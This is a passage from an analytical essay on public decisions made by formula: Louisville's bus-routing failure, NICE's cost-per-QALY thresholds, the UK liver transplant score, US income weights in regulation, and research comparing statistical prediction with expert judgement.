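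This is partly an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, because a measure became unreliable once it was a target. The number of routes in a plan is a proxy measure, because it stands in for something nobody can measure in advance, namely how many buses it will really take to get every child to school on time. Normally a plan with fewer routes is a more efficient one. But someone whose task is to cut routes can also do it by assuming that everything will go faster. An independent audit found these differences between what the district first asked for and what the plan used, according to WHAS11, a local television station:

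| Assumption | District's first figure | Figure in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival before school starts | 15–20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time for each student to get on or off | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes | 70 minutes, or 90 for specialist "magnet" schools |

On a bus with 40 students, the second change cuts the scheduled boarding time by 200 seconds, but the children don't move any faster. The later arrival also removes 10 to 15 minutes that could have absorbed a delay. AlphaRoute told the station that the district had ordered these changes.

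Goodhart's law is only part of the explanation. Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout* (2024) reports that the auditors also found that the plan had left out thousands of stops and that managers had ignored warnings from transport staff. The district had changed its routes, start times and system for assigning children to schools all at once. The company's chief executive called some of the findings untrue in Louisville Public Media's *JCPS, AlphaRoute push back against transportation auditor* (2024).

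The previous year's 730 routes were not the real alternative either, because the district didn't have enough drivers for them. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, casts doubt on whether AI was to blame, since anyone who cut the routes by more than 15% would have caused serious trouble. A planner working by hand might have done just as badly, but would probably have known that a child in a wheelchair needs more than five seconds to board.

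### The price of a year of healthy life

England's health service can't afford every drug that works, so the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises it on which are worth the money. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as less.

Suppose patients on the existing treatment live four years at a quality of 0.5, which is 2 QALYs. With a new drug they would live five years at 0.7, which is 3.5 QALYs. If the drug costs £48,000 more than the existing treatment, each extra QALY costs:

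£48,000 ÷ (3.5 − 2) = £32,000

Until recently, NICE compared this figure with a range of £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a drug below the range would normally pass and one above it would not, while a decision on one inside it depended on other considerations, such as how uncertain the evidence was. The drug in the example would have failed, but the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026, so it might now pass. NICE confirms that the new range is in place and also covers drugs it was already assessing.

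The health minister now sets the range, through a new power to direct NICE. NICE defends this by arguing that an elected government should control how much a tax-funded service spends. The increase, the first since NICE began in 1999, came with a trade deal between Britain and the United States, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE says the new range is meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy. It expects the change to allow three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70 now.

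If the aim is to get the most health from a fixed budget, the threshold should depend on what else the money could buy. Suppose the health service could gain a QALY for £15,000 by hiring more nurses. Then spending £3.2 million on a drug that provides 100 QALYs, at £32,000 each, means giving up about 213 QALYs from extra nurses. A higher threshold helps the identifiable patients who get the drug at the expense of others whom nobody can identify.

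The government also makes exceptions to the rule. NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for very rare diseases, and somewhat higher prices for cures. Someone who wanted only to maximise QALYs would object to paying ten times as much for the same amount of health when the disease is rare. Others would object to QALYs themselves, because an extra year of life counts for less if the patient has a lasting disability. The exceptions may exist because officials know the measure leaves things out, or because some groups of patients campaign better than others.

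Before 1999, local health authorities made many of these decisions, so whether you got a drug could depend on where you lived. NICE's formula replaced that with one answer for the whole country, based on a price that people can look up and argue about. This is fairer and more open, but nobody knows whether the decisions are better or whether England is healthier as a result.

### Who gets a liver

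Until 2018, Britain's transplant service offered a donated liver first to a hospital in the same region, whose doctors gave it to the patient they thought needed it most. Since then it has used a national score for most patients. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the two statistical models behind the score in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long they would survive with the liver. The score combines the two to estimate how much life the transplant would add, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Before the change, the researchers simulated this rule on patients whose records they hadn't used to build the models, alongside rules based only on need or only on survival after the operation.

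The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. It also looks only five years ahead, which matters a great deal for young people. With invented numbers:

| Patient | Years alive out of the next five, without the liver | With the liver | Score | Gain over a whole lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 27 years |
| Aged 60 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 10 years |

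The score favours the older patient, although the younger one would gain almost three times as much life. The designers had a practical reason to stop at five years, since predictions get worse further ahead, but the cutoff also determines who benefits.

After the change, livers moved from younger patients to older ones. Over the same period, fewer patients died soon after joining the list, and the death rate evened out across age groups. So by the standard of saving people who would otherwise die soon, the formula did better than the doctors and regional boundaries it replaced. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to the campaign site agediscrimination.info, but the gap has kept widening.

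Whether this is unfair depends on what you compare. Equal death rates look fair if you think every patient on the list has the same claim to survive, but unfair if you think a person of 25 should come first because she has had less of life. Neither view rests on a statistical mistake, though the statistics may contain mistakes too. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in the Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) warned about results that made little medical sense and argued that patients and doctors should be able to see how such a score works. A patient can ask her doctor why he passed her over, but she would find it much harder to question a score with 28 inputs.

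### Income weights in American regulation

American agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993. The income weights in the 2023 version of their guidance, Circular A-4, worked like the British ones but with an exponent of 1.4. A dollar counted about 2.6 times for households on half the median income, and 0.38 times for households on twice the median. Suppose a rule saves a household in the poorer group $100 and costs one in the richer group $500. The rule has a net cost of $400 without weights but a net benefit of $75 with them, because the gain counts as $264 and the loss as $189.

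Budget officials chose the weights, but most outside experts who reviewed the draft thought the changes to this part of the guidance were a bad idea, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025).

Weighting benefits by income can lead agencies to value saving poor people's lives more than saving rich people's. Agencies value a small reduction in the risk of death partly by what people would pay for it, and richer people would pay more. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* warns that the weights may not exactly cancel out this difference. Suppose that people on half the median income would pay 66% as much as people on the median. Multiplied by their weight of 2.6, that makes preventing a death among them count about 1.7 times as much. Similarly, preventing a death among people on twice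 the median would count about 0.6 times as much. Officials who wanted to treat everyone equally would then value preventing a death in the poorer group about three times as much as in the richer group. They could avoid this by valuing all lives the same and leaving the weights out.

There is almost no evidence of how the weights worked in practice. Agencies had less than a year to use them on new proposals. Febrizio and colleagues explain that the weights applied to most final rules only from January 2025, a few weeks before the new administration withdrew them. The first weighted analysis in the Federal Register was published in 2024. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025), by one of the people who worked on that analysis, defends the weights on the grounds that they count everyone's welfare equally. The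 older guidance, since restored, counts every dollar equally. Cordes (2026), one of the original reviewers, writes about the 2023 version as history.

We can therefore learn little from the weights about whether a better formula improves regulation. They openly took a side on inequality and lasted about 15 months, while cost-benefit analysis itself has lasted for more than 30 years under presidents of both parties.

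### Formulas against experts

Each of these cases has its own history, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the formula. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas more directly, by giving both the same information and checking which predicts better.

An early example comes from Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on 21 factors, such as age and whether they had ever held a job, giving each factor 0 or 1 and adding them up. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares his results with those of two prison psychiatrists:

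| Who predicted | Correct about men expected to keep to parole | Correct about men expected to break it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score did at least as well as either psychiatrist in both columns, and it produced a prediction for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain. Burgess hoped it would make parole more generous and less political. Today many researchers criticise such scores as opaque and unfair.

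In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies comparing formulas with experts and concluded that formulas almost never did worse. Later reviews also found that experts rarely beat formulas, though they often did about as well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered 136 comparisons and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formula was clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, the two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in under 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, the corresponding figures were 52%, 38% and 10%.

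These reviews also count committees' judgements as expert judgement. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) groups discussion among colleagues, such as a case conference, with one person's judgement when comparing informal and formal procedures.

Recht thinks that the result follows almost automatically from the way researchers keep score. Suppose ten prisoners have identical records and seven of them will keep to parole. If you give each of them the same chance p of doing so, your average squared error is:

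0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²

The average error is smallest, at 0.21, when p is 0.7, the actual rate. It is 0.30 if you say 1 and 0.25 if you say 0.5. So anyone judged by average error does best by reporting how often people with that record succeed, and formulas are good at working out such rates.

An expert can beat the formula only by knowing something that isn't in the record. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Someone who sees the plaster cast will make a better prediction than the formula that week. Meehl replied that we should also count how often experts are right when they think they have spotted such an exception, and they are often wrong.

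The research covers only questions with a few possible answers, about large numbers of similar cases, where someone can later check who was right. Formulas also go out of date as people change. Recht notes that doctors may use a risk score for decades even though it stops being accurate within years. And formulas often need experts to collect the information, which experts tend to do well even when they are bad at combining it.

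These studies are mainly about predictions. Burgess's score could estimate how likely a man was to break parole, but not how many crimes it is worth risking to let a hundred men out of prison early. The research gives a government good reason to let a formula estimate what will happen to Ann and Ben, but no reason to let one decide whose interests matter more.

### Why some formulas worked

It is tempting to look for the features that successful formulas share. Four plausible ones are a narrow task, an agreed goal, early feedback, and some way for people to object before it is too late. This is one way to classify the cases:

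| Case | Narrow task | Agreed goal | Early feedback | Way to object | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney exchange | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Worked |
| Boston routes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for officials | Worked |
| Boston start times | Yes | No | No | Only by protesting | Withdrawn |
| San Francisco start times | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Worked |
| Louisville routes | Yes | Mostly | No | Managers ignored it | Failed |
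| NICE | Fairly | No | No | Yes | Has lasted |
| Liver score | Yes | Partly | No | Hardly | Mixed |
| US income weights | No | No | No | Yes | Withdrawn |

Giving a formula a narrow task is not enough to make it work, since Boston's start times and Louisville's buses were narrow tasks too. Early feedback looks more important. Louisville found out quickly that its plan was bad, but only after putting the whole plan into operation. It could have tried the new routes at a few schools first, and timing the boarding of a single bus would have shown that the plan's boarding times were wrong.

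Giving people a way to object also seems to help, though the evidence comes mainly from comparing Boston with San Francisco. The drawback is that a procedure that lets people block a change will usually protect whatever already exists. In Boston, the families who objected kept a timetable that gave most of the city's children worse start times.

NICE doesn't fit the pattern well. People have argued about its goal from the start, and it can take years to learn whether a drug was worth buying, yet it has lasted for 27 years. It may have lasted without working well. Or people may tolerate a formula they dislike if they can see the rule and the government is accountable for the number in it.

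People resist changes that take something from one group to benefit another, whatever method produces them, and this may explain more than any of the other four explanations. New start times, liver scores and income weights all involved such a transfer, whereas kidney exchange and better bus routes left almost nobody worse off. If this is right, Boston's timetable failed more because it made so many people worse off than because a computer produced it, and a committee that proposed the same changes would have met the same opposition.

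Eight cases can't settle which explanation is right. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations don't appear in the table. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to judge that the goal was "agreed" wherever things went well. Thousands of school districts use routing software that attracts little attention, while the cases here are well known because they went unusually well or badly.

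The evidence has a bigger gap for decisions made by people. When a formula strands children at a bus stop, journalists report that an algorithm failed. When officials plan a timetable by hand and it slowly gets worse for 27 years, as Boston's did, there is no day when it first fails and no single decision to investigate. A fair test of the third premise would need a list of public decisions drawn up before anyone knew the results, with formulas making some of them and people making the rest. Psychologists have come close to this for predictions about individuals, but nobody seems to have tried it for choices that trade one group's interests against another's.
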